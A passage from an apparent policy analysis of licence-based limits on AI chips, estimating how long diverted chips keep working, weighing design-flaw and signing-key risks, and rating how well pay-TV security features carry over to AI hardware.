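
If 1,000 chips were diverted with between zero and 30 days left on their licences, or 15 on average, about 667 would still work after ten days, 333 after 20 and none after 30. Together they would provide 15,000 chip-days of use, the same as running 41 chips for a year.

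That result depends heavily on the assumptions. Smugglers who took the 1,000 chips with the newest licences would get an average of 28.5 days of use from each. If the authority took 45 days to notice the diversion and kept renewing licences in the meantime, 1,000 randomly chosen chips would run for an average of 60 days. In Petrie's designs, the average could be close to zero, because the chips would lose their allowance when the smugglers unplugged them.

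If the chips shared a design flaw, any owner could remove the limit and keep running them after their licences expired. The maximum unauthorised use is more than 240 times that of the diversion. An update could protect chips whose owners installed it before trying the attack, but it would not relock the others.

Someone who stole the signing key could write a valid licence for every chip without opening any of them, and could make those licences last for years instead of 30 days. Petrie suggests using different signing keys for different batches of chips. With ten batches of 1,000, one stolen key would unlock at most 1,000 chips, or 365,000 chip-days a year. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence, so that a thief would have to compromise more than one of them.

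Stronger protection for the signing key must not make the key easy to lose. If someone destroyed every copy, the authority could not renew any licences. About 333 of the 10,000 chips would stop each day, and all would be idle within a month. Petrie therefore recommends encrypted backups in several places.

### Rating each feature

The example is also a reason to hire people to attack a design before it goes on sale, since one shared flaw could let users remove the limits on every chip. CNAS recommends such testing and suggests a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips. As with receiver chips, the tests should include attacks that start in software.

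No source assigns the ratings below, which are analysis and assume that the chip's owner is willing to attack it.

| Pay-TV feature | Counterpart in AI chips | How well it carries over | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret custom circuits | Licence checks built into the circuits | Poorly | The owner already has the genuine circuits and only has to bypass the checks |
| A control word that the receiver needs | Encrypted firmware or model weights | Partly | It can protect a model, but one leaked copy works on many chips |
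| Pairing | A licence for one chip, or encrypted links within a cluster | Partly | Individual licences are easy to issue, but an altered chip could accept the wrong one |
| Key ladder | A unique secret in each chip, with separate keys for each job | Partly | It protects attestations, links and models, but a licence check may not use a secret |
| Regular key changes | Expiring licences | Well | The authority can cut off an offline chip, provided that the check still works |
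| Secrets inside the receiver chip | Keys and checks on the AI chip itself | Well | It removes exposed connections, though new hardware takes years to spread |
| Replaceable cards | Firmware updates that the owner cannot reverse | Poorly | An update cannot lock a chip that its owner has already freed |
| Testing by specialist attackers | The same, including attacks that start in software | Well | One shared flaw could free every chip |
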